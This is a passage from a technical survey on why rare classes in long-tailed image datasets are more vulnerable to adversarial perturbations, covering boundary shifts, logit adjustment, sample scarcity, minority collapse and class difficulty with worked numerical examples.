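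At a ratio of 100, this raises the common class's error under attack to 16%, from 1.6% with the ordinary classifier and 0.05% with the attack-resistant one. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, the change is clearly worthwhile, because it lowers the average error under attack from 45% with the attack-resistant classifier to 16%. In a population where the common class is 100 times as frequent, it raises the overall error under attack from 0.94% with the attack-resistant classifier to 16%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a rare case than to raise a false alarm.

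Equal weighting raises the common-class error more when the classes overlap more, as *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* proves for large ratios. In the worked example at a ratio of 100, equal weighting raises the ordinary classifier's common-class error on unaltered inputs from 0.08% to 2.3%. For the attack-resistant classifier under attack, the classes are effectively half as far apart, and the error rises from 0.05% to 16%.

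The same paper tested this with deep networks trained on 50 horses and 5,000 cats from CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, weighting horses more heavily lowered accuracy on cats only slightly. After adversarial training with equal weights per image, the network classified every cat correctly but no horses. When each horse counted 150 times, accuracy on unaltered images was about 60% for both animals, and robust accuracy was about 50% for both.

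This fits the model only in part. The weights did move the boundary, and accuracy fell on cats by as much as it rose on horses. But 50% is chance level for two classes, so the network had barely learned to tell attacked horses from attacked cats. The class ratio can explain why the network never predicted "horse" without the weights, but not why it did so poorly with them. Having only 50 training horses may be part of the reason.

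Training with a larger perturbation budget for the rare class can also move the boundary back. In a related model, Zhang and colleagues show that the sign of $b$ determines which class has more errors, both with and without an attack, and that suitable budgets can bring $b$ to zero. In the worked example, however, this method works only up to a ratio of about 7.4, at which point training would have to leave the common class unperturbed.

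### How the offset arises in a deep network

A deep network has no single constant $b$ that someone sets to minimise errors. It acquires a similar offset through training. For a training image of class $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each class score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y).$$

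Each image thus raises the score of its own class and lowers the score of every other class in proportion to the probability the network assigns to that other class.

During the first pass through CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%. Each of the 100 truck images raises the truck score with a strength of 0.9, for a total of 90. Each of the other 13,900 or so images lowers it with a strength of 0.1, for a total of about 1,390. For aeroplanes, the most common class, the upward total is 4,500 and the downward total is about 900.

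If the network can add a constant to each class score, the constant for trucks keeps falling until the average probability of "truck" matches the share of trucks in the training set, 0.7%. The two totals balance only at that point. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) calls this effect "discouraging gradients" from common classes to rare ones, and describes an earlier loss designed to reduce it in object detection.

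Wu and colleagues found a related imbalance in the last layer of their networks. That layer multiplies each class's weights $W_i$ by the list of features $f(x)$ that the earlier layers have computed from the image. They write the score as

$$z_i = \lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert\cos\theta_i + b_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two lists, viewed as arrows, and the double bars denote length. The length of $W_i$ roughly decreased from the common classes to the rare ones.

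A class with a shorter arrow gets a smaller region. Suppose two classes have arrows at right angles, the rare one half as long as the common one, and the constants $b_i$ are zero. If the arrows were equally long, the boundary would lie 45 degrees from each. Instead it lies about 27 degrees from the rare arrow and 63 degrees from the common one, so the classifier assigns an image halfway between the two arrows to the common class.

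Changing the constants $b_i$ can move the boundary back, but Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker can overcome this correction by lengthening $f(x)$. The correction is fixed, while the advantage of the longer arrow grows with the length of $f(x)$. In their networks, successful attacks tended to lengthen the features more than failed ones did.

They therefore tested a classifier that ignores both lengths and uses only the angles. On CIFAR-10-LT, 48% of its correct answers survived AutoAttack, compared with 45% for the standard classifier. This gain is small and averaged over all classes, so the lengths probably account for only a small part of the vulnerability.

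### Subtracting the logarithm of class frequency

Logit adjustment removes the offset directly. ("Logit" is another word for a class score.) *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives it from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of class $y$ given an image $x$ in the training data is

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P_{\text{train}}(y).$$

The first factor measures how typical the image is of the class, and the second is the share of the class in the training set. A network that has minimised the usual loss reproduces these probabilities, so its scores are, up to a term shared by all classes,

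$$z_y = \log P(x \mid y) + \log P_{\text{train}}(y).$$

Subtracting $\log P_{\text{train}}(y)$ from each score leaves only the part that depends on the image. The class with the highest remaining score is the best answer when all classes are equally likely. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) notes that this correction is statistically consistent for minimising the average error per class, meaning that it gives the classifier with the lowest such error once the probabilities are correct.

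In the Gaussian model, subtracting $\ln r$ from the log-odds undoes the shift exactly. The ordinary classifier's log-odds in favour of the common class are $2\sqrt{n}\,\eta\,s + \ln r$, which are zero at the shifted boundary. Without $\ln r$, they are zero at the midpoint. The same subtraction works for the attack-resistant classifier, whose boundary has moved farther because its log-odds, $2\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)s + \ln r$, change more slowly with $s$. For the largest and smallest classes in CIFAR-10-LT, the correction is $\ln 50$, or 3.9.

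Balanced softmax makes the correction during training instead. It adds $\log n_i$ to the score of each class when computing the loss, where $n_i$ is the number of training images in the class, and leaves it out when the network is used. The added term already accounts for the class ratio, so the network's own scores don't have to. Wu and colleagues rewrite the loss to show the effect on each pair of classes:

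$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,z_i - z_y + \log(n_i/n_y)}\Big).$$

To have the same loss as without the correction, a truck's score has to beat the aeroplane score by an extra 3.9, while an aeroplane's score can be 3.9 lower relative to the truck score. Wu and colleagues regard this leniency as a drawback because the network then learns less distinctive features for common classes.

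Removing the offset by subtracting the logarithms from an adversarially trained network's scores raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT by about 12 points, to 74.25%, but raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by only about two points, to 30.45%. Overlap between classes may be one reason for the smaller gain under attack. If attacked images of different classes are hard to tell apart, moving the boundary mostly replaces errors on one class with errors on another, as it did with the horses and cats.

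The correction also helped the classifier that uses only angles. When Wu and colleagues applied a stronger version of the subtraction to this classifier, trained without any correction, its clean accuracy rose from 63.51% to 75.98%. A network therefore can't store the offset only in the lengths of its weights, since this classifier has no lengths to correct.

The derivation assumes that the uncorrected scores reflect the true probabilities in the training data, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. It also assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this second assumption holds less well for rare classes, because a few training images poorly represent the variety of new ones.

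### Where the linear model stops being a guide

The shift of $\ln r/(2\sqrt{n}\,\eta)$ depends on overlap between the classes. If a boundary can separate all the training examples, there are no doubtful cases to assign. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* explains that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on such data eventually settles on the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the class weights. This may be why weighting the horses had so little effect after ordinary training. Deep networks can often fit their training images perfectly, so the formula can't be used to estimate the shift after ordinary training. It is probably more useful after adversarial training, which separates the training images less well.

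Corollary 1 also relies on the simplifying assumption that every feature is equally informative, so the ordinary and attack-resistant classifiers use the same weights and differ only in the position of the boundary. In the formulas of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues, the attack-resistant classifier gives zero weight to any independent feature whose centre is closer to zero than ε, because an attacker could reverse it.

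This can overturn the corollary. Suppose the worked example has 100 additional weak features with centres at ±0.2. At a ratio of 10, the ordinary classifier uses them and gets only 0.8% of the rare class wrong on unaltered inputs, but 97% under attack. The attack-resistant classifier ignores them and gets 56% wrong under attack, as before. Adversarial training would now help the rare class considerably. Real networks can behave either way. At 2/255, Cho and colleagues found that adversarial training harmed the rare classes. At 8/255, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary training on CIFAR-10-LT gave no correct answers in any class, so adversarial training could not have lowered accuracy further.

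The two-class case also misses some of what happens with three or more classes. Dobriban and colleagues give an example of three bell curves in a row, where the outer classes have 35% of the examples each and the middle one has 30%. The ordinary classifier keeps a region for the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class makes fewer errors under attack. The class ratio is less than 1.2 to one, so the middle class disappears mainly because it has neighbours on both sides. They also found that a slight change in the ratio or the budget can make the best boundary jump with three classes, which never happens with two.

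The model also assumes that the classifier uses the exact centre and spread of both classes, so moving the boundary is enough to restore the rare class to the accuracy it would have had with equal numbers. A network trained on 50 images of horses has to estimate what horses look like, and moving the boundary cannot correct a poor estimate.

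## How too few examples leave the rare class poorly separated

A classifier trained on few examples of a class can form only a rough estimate of what the class looks like. This may make the class vulnerable, because a rough estimate can be good enough for unaltered inputs and still fail under attack. Many small errors in the estimate tend to cancel out on an ordinary input, but an attacker can alter the input so that they add up instead.

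### Why resisting an attack takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for a simple model. An input has $d$ features and belongs to one of two equally common classes, with centres at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so within each class the mean of a typical feature is about 1 away from zero. Each feature has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

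With high probability, a single training example is enough to build a classifier that gets at most 1% of unaltered inputs wrong. The classifier uses the example itself as its weights, with the sign reversed if it came from the class at $-\theta$. To score a new input, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the $d$ products. The parts that come from $\theta$ all have the same sign and add up to about $d$ in magnitude, while the noise mostly cancels.

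Under attack, the noise no longer cancels, because the attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise enlarges that sum. If the classifier averages $n$ examples instead of using one, the noise in each weight shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and adds roughly $d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ to the sum. The attack fails only if $\epsilon$ times this amount is less than $d$, which requires $n$ to be larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. When $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, the required number of examples is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

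The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues make this rough argument exact. For budgets between $\tfrac{1}{4}d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}$, averaging a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples gives an error of at most 1% under attack, with high probability. For smaller budgets one example is enough. In the other direction, if $\theta$ is itself random and the noise is of order $d^{1/4}$, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing with fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples. The number needed therefore satisfies

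$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

for two constants $c$ and $c'$.

The impossibility result covers deep networks as well as linear classifiers. With few noisy examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is the average of the examples shrunk towards zero. If every entry of that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Given only the training data, the two classes then look identical, so no classifier can tell them apart.

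### What this implies for a class with a hundred examples

The theorem shows how the requirement grows with the number of features, but it doesn't show that a hundred examples are too few. With 3,072 features, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the proofs guarantee 1% error on unaltered inputs from one example if the noise $\sigma$ is at most about 0.69. At that noise level, two examples are enough to guarantee 1% error under attack at a budget of 1/4, and eight are enough at a budget of 1/2. At a budget of 1/4, the impossibility result rules out learning from a single example only when inputs have more than about 140 billion features.

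Photographs are harder to classify than data from this model, since one picture is not enough to learn to recognise trucks. The model also has no rare class. Its two class centres are mirror images, so an example of either class gives equal information about both, and $n$ counts the examples of both classes together. If one class were scarce, a learner that knew about the symmetry could work out the scarce class's centre from the common class.

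The experiments in the same paper are better evidence about images. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Every subset had balanced classes, so the class ratio can't have affected the results. Reaching a given accuracy always took far more training images under attack than without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before accuracy on attacked ones. On the full CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones.

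This is strong evidence that scarcity reduces robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. However, it concerns datasets in which all classes shrink together, so it does not show what happens to one small class among large ones.

The number of extra examples needed also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each feature to the nearer value removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of images that networks needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

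Some of the extra examples can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into how often the prediction is wrong and how often a perturbation changes it. Measuring the second doesn't require labels. The paper shows that with enough unlabelled data, learning to resist attack can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. This would help a rare class less, because an unlabelled collection probably contains few examples of it too. If new lesions came in the same proportions as in HAM10000, collecting 1,000 more dermatofibromas would take about 87,000 photographs.

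*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that training attack-resistant models on more data can raise their clean accuracy, lower it, or make it dip before it recovers.

### A worked example with one scarce class

A simple classifier shows what happens when only one class is scarce. It averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Suppose inputs have 1,000 features, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and the true class means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The squared length of $\mu$ is 50, so the squared distance between the means is 200. The training set has 1,000 examples of the common class and 10 of the rare class.

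Averaging $n$ examples leaves noise of variance $1/n$ in each feature, which puts the estimated mean at a squared distance of about $1000/n$ from the true one. That is 1 for the common class and 100 for the rare class. A new input is also at a squared distance of about 1,000 from its true mean because of its own noise. The errors point in unrelated directions, so the average squared distances simply add up:

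| New input | To the common average | To the rare average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000 + 1 = 1,001 | 1,000 + 200 + 100 = 1,300 | 299 |
| Rare | 1,000 + 200 + 1 = 1,201 | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 101 |

Noise in the rare class's average increases its measured distance from every input, including rare ones. This moves the boundary towards the rare class, even though the classifier does not use class frequencies.

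The distance from an input to the boundary is the difference in the last column divided by twice the distance between the two estimated means. That distance is $\sqrt{200+1+100}$, or 17.3, so an average common input is 8.6 from the boundary and an average rare input 2.9. The same calculation for other numbers of examples gives:

| Common and rare examples | Common class to boundary | Rare class to boundary | Rare-class robust accuracy |
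|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 7.0 | 7.0 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 and 10 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 46% |
| 10 and 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 98% |
| 100,000 and 1,000 | 7.1 | 7.0 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 and 10, offset corrected | 5.8 | 5.8 | 99.7% |

The last column assumes an attack that can move an input by a Euclidean distance of 3. Spread evenly over 1,000 features, this changes each feature by about 0.09, less than a tenth of the noise.

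Without an attack, the classifier trained on 1,000 common and 10 rare examples correctly identifies 99.8% of the rare class. The attack overturns more than half of those correct answers, so a class that the classifier recognises well can still be easy to attack.

The gap requires both scarcity and imbalance. With 100,000 and 1,000 examples, the ratio is still 100, but the two classes are almost equally far from the boundary. With 10 examples of each, both are at 5.0. Discarding 990 of the common examples would even make the rare class safer, because the noise in the two averages would then balance.

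Because the size of the noise is predictable, the classifier can correct for it by subtracting $1000/n$ from each squared distance. Both classes are then 5.8 from the boundary. Logit adjustment, which corrects for class frequency, would be far too weak, because it would change the log-odds by only $\ln 100$, or 4.6, whereas the noise has shifted them by 49.5.

The correction doesn't restore the original 7.0 because it moves the boundary without undoing its tilt. The line between the estimated means points about 35 degrees away from the line between the true means, compared with about 6 degrees when both classes have 1,000 examples, and the boundary is tilted by the same angle. The remaining loss of 1.2 affects both classes equally.

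### Why rare classes still lose more when there are many

With only two classes, a poor estimate of one spoils the boundary for both. With several common and several rare classes, all with true means equally far apart, a common class also has boundaries with other common classes. Before any correction, an average common input is 7.0 from the boundary with another common class and 8.6 from the boundary with a rare one. Its nearest boundary is therefore as far away as it would be if no class were scarce, while a rare input is 2.9 from its nearest boundary.

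After the correction, a common input is 5.8 from its closest rival, which is now a rare class. A rare input is only 5.0 from its closest rival, because that rival is also a rare class and both averages are noisy. The small remaining gap comes from the boundaries between rare classes.

Cao and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a general bound on errors. For a network that classifies all its training examples correctly, the error on class $j$ is, up to constant factors, at most

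$$\frac{1}{\gamma_j}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n_j}} + \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n_j}},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of training examples in the class, $n$ is the total number, and $C$ measures how complicated a function the network can represent. The margin $\gamma_j$ is the smallest score gap among the training examples of the class. A class with few examples needs a larger gap to get the same guarantee.

For two classes, shifting the boundary increases one margin by as much as it reduces the other. Ignoring the smaller term and the common factor, the best position minimises

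$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

with $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ held fixed. At the minimum, $\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1} = \gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2}$, so each margin should be proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. A class with 100 examples should have a margin about 2.7 times that of a class with 5,000. Compared with equal margins, this lowers the bound by only about 17%.

Cao and colleagues extend the rule to more than two classes by analogy, without a proof. Their training loss, LDAM, subtracts an amount proportional to $n_y^{-1/4}$ from the score of the true class, so the network has to score the true class higher on rare examples to achieve the same loss. They tested it on a version of CIFAR-10 with five classes of 5,000 images and five of 50. The error on unaltered test images was 23.1%, compared with 27.7% under the same training schedule with an equal margin for every class.

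The theory supports giving rare classes wider margins, but only for clean accuracy. Its bound is an upper limit on error, so a high value for a rare class doesn't prove that the class's error is high. The bound also concerns score gaps, not distances. The theory's link to adversarial attacks is therefore a conjecture.

### When the weights of rare classes merge

The class ratio can also harm the boundaries between rare classes, as Fang, He and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They replaced a deep network with the much simpler problem of finding the features and last-layer weights that give the lowest loss. The features of each training image can take any values, subject to a limit on their average squared length. A similar limit applies to the last layer's weight vectors, one for each class.

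If the classes are the same size, the solution is symmetrical. All images of a class have the same features, and the weight vectors are equally long and as far apart as possible. With ten classes, any two weight vectors are about 96 degrees apart.

Larger classes account for most of the loss, so the solution uses more of the limited total length to separate them. As the imbalance ratio grows, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together. In numerical solutions they merge completely at a finite ratio, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. They prove the weaker result that the differences between these vectors vanish as the ratio tends to infinity. Once the vectors merge, the network gives every rare class the same probability for any given image, so it can't tell them apart even on its training images.

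The vectors also merged at high ratios in two types of real network, trained on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of clothing pictures. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the rare classes at five or six images each and enlarged only the common classes. Accuracy on the rare classes was nonetheless worse at a ratio of 1,000, where the vectors had merged or were about to.

Minority collapse is therefore an effect of the ratio, although it looks like a failure to learn from too few examples. In the usual experiments on attacks, which have ratios of 10 to 100, rare classes probably merge partially rather than collapse completely, because the angles between them already shrink at ratios too low for complete collapse. Fang and colleagues state that adversarial perturbations would make the problem worse, but they neither prove nor test this.

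### Angles between classes and the reach of an attack

In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) measured the smallest angle between any two weight vectors in attacked networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, where the rarest class has only five images. The angle was larger with their training method, MCAT, than with the methods they compared it with. Networks with a larger angle also tended to have higher robust accuracy on the rare classes.

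They offer a theorem to explain this. It assumes that features and weight vectors have length 1 and that a perturbation of size ε moves the features by at most $L\epsilon$. If the smallest angle is $\theta_{\min}$, the theorem states that no perturbation can change the prediction for any input as long as

$$\epsilon < \frac{\sin(\theta_{\min}/2)}{L}.$$

This can't be true for every input, because an input very close to the boundary changes class after a tiny perturbation, however wide the angles are. The error in the proof is the claim that there is a minimum score gap for all inputs.

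Merging weight vectors does provably reduce the feature-space margin of typical images, meaning those whose features point exactly along the weight vector of their own class. The distance of these features from the boundary with another class is $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. It is 0.75 at 96 degrees and 0.26 at 30 degrees. How much the smaller margin helps an attacker depends on how far a change in pixels can move the features, which may differ between classes.

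The measurements are suggestive but limited, because the smallest angle is one number for the whole network and may not belong to a pair of rare classes. When Xian and colleagues strengthened the loss term that spreads the vectors apart, the smallest angle and the rare classes' robust accuracy both rose. This is better evidence than a correlation between trained networks, although the change could have improved rare classes in other ways.

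Xian and colleagues also attribute some of the damage directly to scarcity. They argue that when a class has few examples, the attacks used in training push its features into regions with no real data, so the network learns a boundary in the wrong place. They measured this drift as the distance from a set of features produced by a small generator for each class, and found it was especially large for rare classes after standard adversarial training. But the generator's training objective, as written, pairs random inputs with unrelated images, so the generator can do no better than output the average features of the class every time. For the rarest class, that average comes from five images, so part of the apparent drift could be error in the average, as in the nearest-mean example.

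### Small regions lie close to the boundary

There is a firmer geometric reason why a class that the network seldom predicts should be easy to attack. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns lists of random, normally distributed numbers into images. Any classifier then divides the space of these lists into regions, one for each predicted class. If a region contains a share $p$ of all the images, their theorem implies that the share of its images within distance $t$ of another region is at least

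$$\frac{\Phi(a+t) - \Phi(a)}{p}, \qquad a = \Phi^{-1}(1-p).$$

For a distance of 1, this is 68% if the region holds half of all images and 96% if it holds 1% of them. With 100 numbers per list, a typical list is about 10 away from the all-zero list, so a distance of 1 is a fairly small change.

This link has been proved, and it holds whatever made the region small. Cho and colleagues' network recognised so few trucks that its truck region held only a small percentage of the test images, unless it often mistook other things for trucks. However, the proved link does not directly involve the number of training examples, and a short distance between lists means a short distance between pictures only if the generator is smooth.

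### Memorised examples

Scarcity can also occur within a class, when the training set contains only one example of a rare subtype. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, counts an example as memorised to the extent that including it in the training set makes a model more likely to predict its label correctly. He proved that when data contain many rare subtypes, a learning method may have to memorise such examples to get close to the best possible accuracy, because a single example may be the only information available about its subtype.

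Memorisation seems to help much less against attacks. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that memorising atypical images improved clean accuracy on atypical test images but hardly improved their robust accuracy. Memorising some of them also lowered accuracy on typical images. The difference between clean and robust accuracy resembles the model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which a single example can be enough to classify unaltered inputs but not attacked ones.

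Atypical images can occur in classes of any size, so applying these findings to rare classes requires a further inference. A fire engine might appear only once among 100 training images of trucks, but probably dozens of times among 5,000. If so, a network trained on the smaller set would rely more on memorised images to recognise trucks, and an attack should overturn more of its correct answers. Scarcity could plausibly make a class easier to attack in this way, but this remains a conjecture.

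## Whether rarity or class difficulty is the cause

Explanations based on the class ratio and on the shortage of examples both attribute vulnerability to class size. But some classes are much harder for networks than others even when all classes are the same size, so a rare class could be easy to attack for reasons unrelated to its rarity.

### Unequal robustness in balanced data

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained attack-resistant networks on six standard image datasets and compared robust accuracy class by class. The gap between the best and worst classes was 6 percentage points on MNIST, 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, and 80 points among 12 sampled ImageNet classes.

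The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for standard adversarial training under PGD, with 5,000 training images per class. The last column shows how many of those images each class keeps in CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50.

| Class | Robust accuracy, balanced CIFAR-10 | Images kept in CIFAR-10-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 63.8% | 5,000 |
| Car | 71.6% | 3,237 |
| Bird | 39.1% | 2,096 |
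| Cat | 25.3% | 1,357 |
| Deer | 36.7% | 878 |
| Dog | 38.6% | 568 |
| Frog | 57.4% | 368 |
| Horse | 59.5% | 238 |
| Ship | 63.1% | 154 |
| Truck | 66.8% | 100 |

Tian and colleagues tested four defences against five attacks. In all 20 combinations, cats had the lowest robust accuracy and cars the highest. Ordinary PGD probably understates the gap between classes. When they rescaled one network's scores to make PGD stronger, robust accuracy fell from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer, but only from 79.3% to 71.8% for cars.

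These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from low clean accuracy. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports clean accuracy and accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 for four classes of balanced CIFAR-10. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Share surviving |
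|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 70% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 63% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 46% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 27% |

The attack overturned 73% of the correct answers on cats and 30% of those on cars. A gap this large in conditional attack success can therefore arise even when no class is rare.

Adversarial training seems to magnify existing differences between classes rather than create them, just as it magnifies the difference between common and rare classes. Xu and colleagues call the differences after ordinary training negligible and blame adversarial training for the gap, but in their own results the ordinary network misclassified cats about six times as often as cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also found clear differences after ordinary training, and larger ones after adversarial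 training.

### Classes with close neighbours

Benz and colleagues tested whether the weak classes are weak because of the data or because of the network. They wrote down their protocol in advance, then trained many types of network on the same datasets. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy lay above or below the average, and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern. The similarity was above 0.93 for every pair of network types on CIFAR-10, and above 0.88 for every pair on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, learning rate schedule or weight decay made even less difference, with similarities above 0.97. For five types of adversarially trained network on ImageNet, every pair had a similarity above 0.92.

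The agreement was weaker on simple digits, at 0.64 between two small networks trained on MNIST. For photographs, though, the result is good evidence that difficulty is mostly a property of the data.

Benz and colleagues conjecture that a class is hard when another class has very similar features, as cats and dogs do. The boundary between the two classes then has to pass close to images of both. Tian and colleagues found errors that fit this explanation. Under attack, networks confused cats and dogs with each other, and likewise the digits 6 and 8, but they almost never mistook a dog for a truck. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) links unequal robustness both to the classes that images belong to and to the classes that networks mistake them for.

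Similarity between classes may not be the only reason some are more vulnerable. Tian and colleagues improved robust accuracy in the most vulnerable class by changing the backgrounds of the images, so some of the fragility comes from backgrounds that several animals share. Wu and colleagues plotted the features of a network trained on balanced CIFAR-10 and found that those of cat images were more scattered than those of other classes and also overlapped with them.

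### A hard class can look like a rare one

The bell-curve calculation that predicted the robust accuracy of rare classes from their clean accuracy also works roughly for hard classes. Xu and colleagues' figures for cars imply that the attack reaches 1.14 standard deviations. The same reach would give a robust accuracy of 23% for cats and 30% for dogs, and the measured values were 17% and 34%. Most of cats' extra vulnerability is therefore associated with their low clean accuracy, as it is for rare classes, so conditional attack success alone isn't enough to distinguish a hard class from a rare one.

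A displaced boundary doesn't show whether rarity or class difficulty is the cause either, because the boundary can also shift when classes are equally common. Xu and colleagues analyse two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions, one $K$ times as spread out as the other. They prove that the linear classifier with the fewest errors misclassifies more of the spread-out class than of the compact one. The linear classifier with the fewest errors under attack misclassifies even more of the spread-out class on unaltered inputs, and less of the compact class.

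A variant of the worked example from the class-ratio model shows the size of the effect. The class centres are again at 2 and −2 and the attack moves an input by 1, but the classes are now equally common and one has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.

| Classifier | Compact-class error: unaltered, attacked | Spread-out-class error: unaltered, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8%, 25.5% | 12.1%, 25.1% |
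| Attack-resistant | 1.3%, 10.8% | 18.9%, 35.2% |

Making the classifier resistant to attack moves the boundary by 0.58 towards the spread-out class. That class's error under attack rises from 25% to 35%, although the average error over both classes falls slightly. Cho and colleagues derived the same harm to rare classes from the class ratio.

If difficulty worked only by shifting the decision boundary, giving more weight to the hard classes would remove the gap. Xu and colleagues tried this on balanced CIFAR-10, and also trained the hard classes with larger perturbation budgets. Their most effective combination lowered the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, which was still about 17 points above the average error of 52.7%. Moving the boundary can redistribute errors between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, but doesn't make the classes less similar. Three years later,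 *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained networks as unsatisfactory.

### The rarest class is always a truck

CIFAR-10-LT and Cho and colleagues' CIFAR-100-LT both use a fixed class order, so the same classes are always the rare ones. When one of the common classes is easy, rarity therefore looks more harmful than it is.

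Class difficulty may explain part of the gap in robust accuracy between classes in CIFAR-10-LT. On balanced data, average robust accuracy is 67.7% for aeroplanes and cars and 48.3% for the other eight classes, calculated from Tian and colleagues' figures. Zhao and colleagues compared the same two groups on CIFAR-10-LT and found 78.6% and 13.2%. About 19 of the 65 points between the groups may therefore have been there before any images were removed. This is a rough estimate, because the networks differed and the effects of difficulty and rarity may not add up.

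The fixed order of the classes strengthens the case for rarity at the rare end, because trucks, the rarest class, are among the easiest. Their robust accuracy is 66.8% on balanced data, and they were above average in all 20 of Tian and colleagues' combinations. Cho and colleagues' network, trained on 100 truck images and 5,000 aeroplane images, had a robust accuracy of 1.0% on trucks. Differences between the two networks or any inherent difficulty with trucks can hardly explain a fall that large.

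Training on several versions of a dataset, with different classes made rare in each, would properly separate the effect of rarity from that of the class itself. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* reports a partial test, which used 50 images of horses and 5,000 of cats, the hardest class in CIFAR-10. On balanced data, horses withstand attack far better than cats, yet the adversarially trained network recognised no horses, so rarity outweighed difficulty. However, cats outnumbered horses 100 to one, and the experiment left out dogs, which account for much of the difficulty of classifying cats.

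### The same number of images, with fewer rivals

Wu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of imbalance and scarcity by training on three versions of CIFAR-10: the full dataset, CIFAR-10-LT, and a balanced set with as many images in total as CIFAR-10-LT, or about 1,400 per class. They present the class-by-class results only as a plot, so the directions of the differences are clearer than their sizes.

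Every class did worse in the small balanced set than in the full one. The imbalance ratio was 1 in both, so scarcity alone caused this drop, which agrees with what Schmidt and colleagues found on balanced subsets.

Imbalance had a separate effect on the common classes, which withstood attack better after training on CIFAR-10-LT than after training on either balanced set. CIFAR-10-LT has the same 5,000 aeroplane images as the full dataset, so for that class only the number of images in other classes changed.

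Cats are a better test, because they are hard to classify and also lost most of their images. CIFAR-10-LT keeps 1,357 of the 5,000, yet Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy on cats than after training on the full dataset. They attribute this to cats outnumbering the six classes after them in the list. Cats' share of the dataset barely changes, from 10% in the balanced version to 9.7% in CIFAR-10-LT, so it can't explain the gain. But cats now outnumber dogs by 2.4 to one, so the network probably labels more of the images that could be either as cats.

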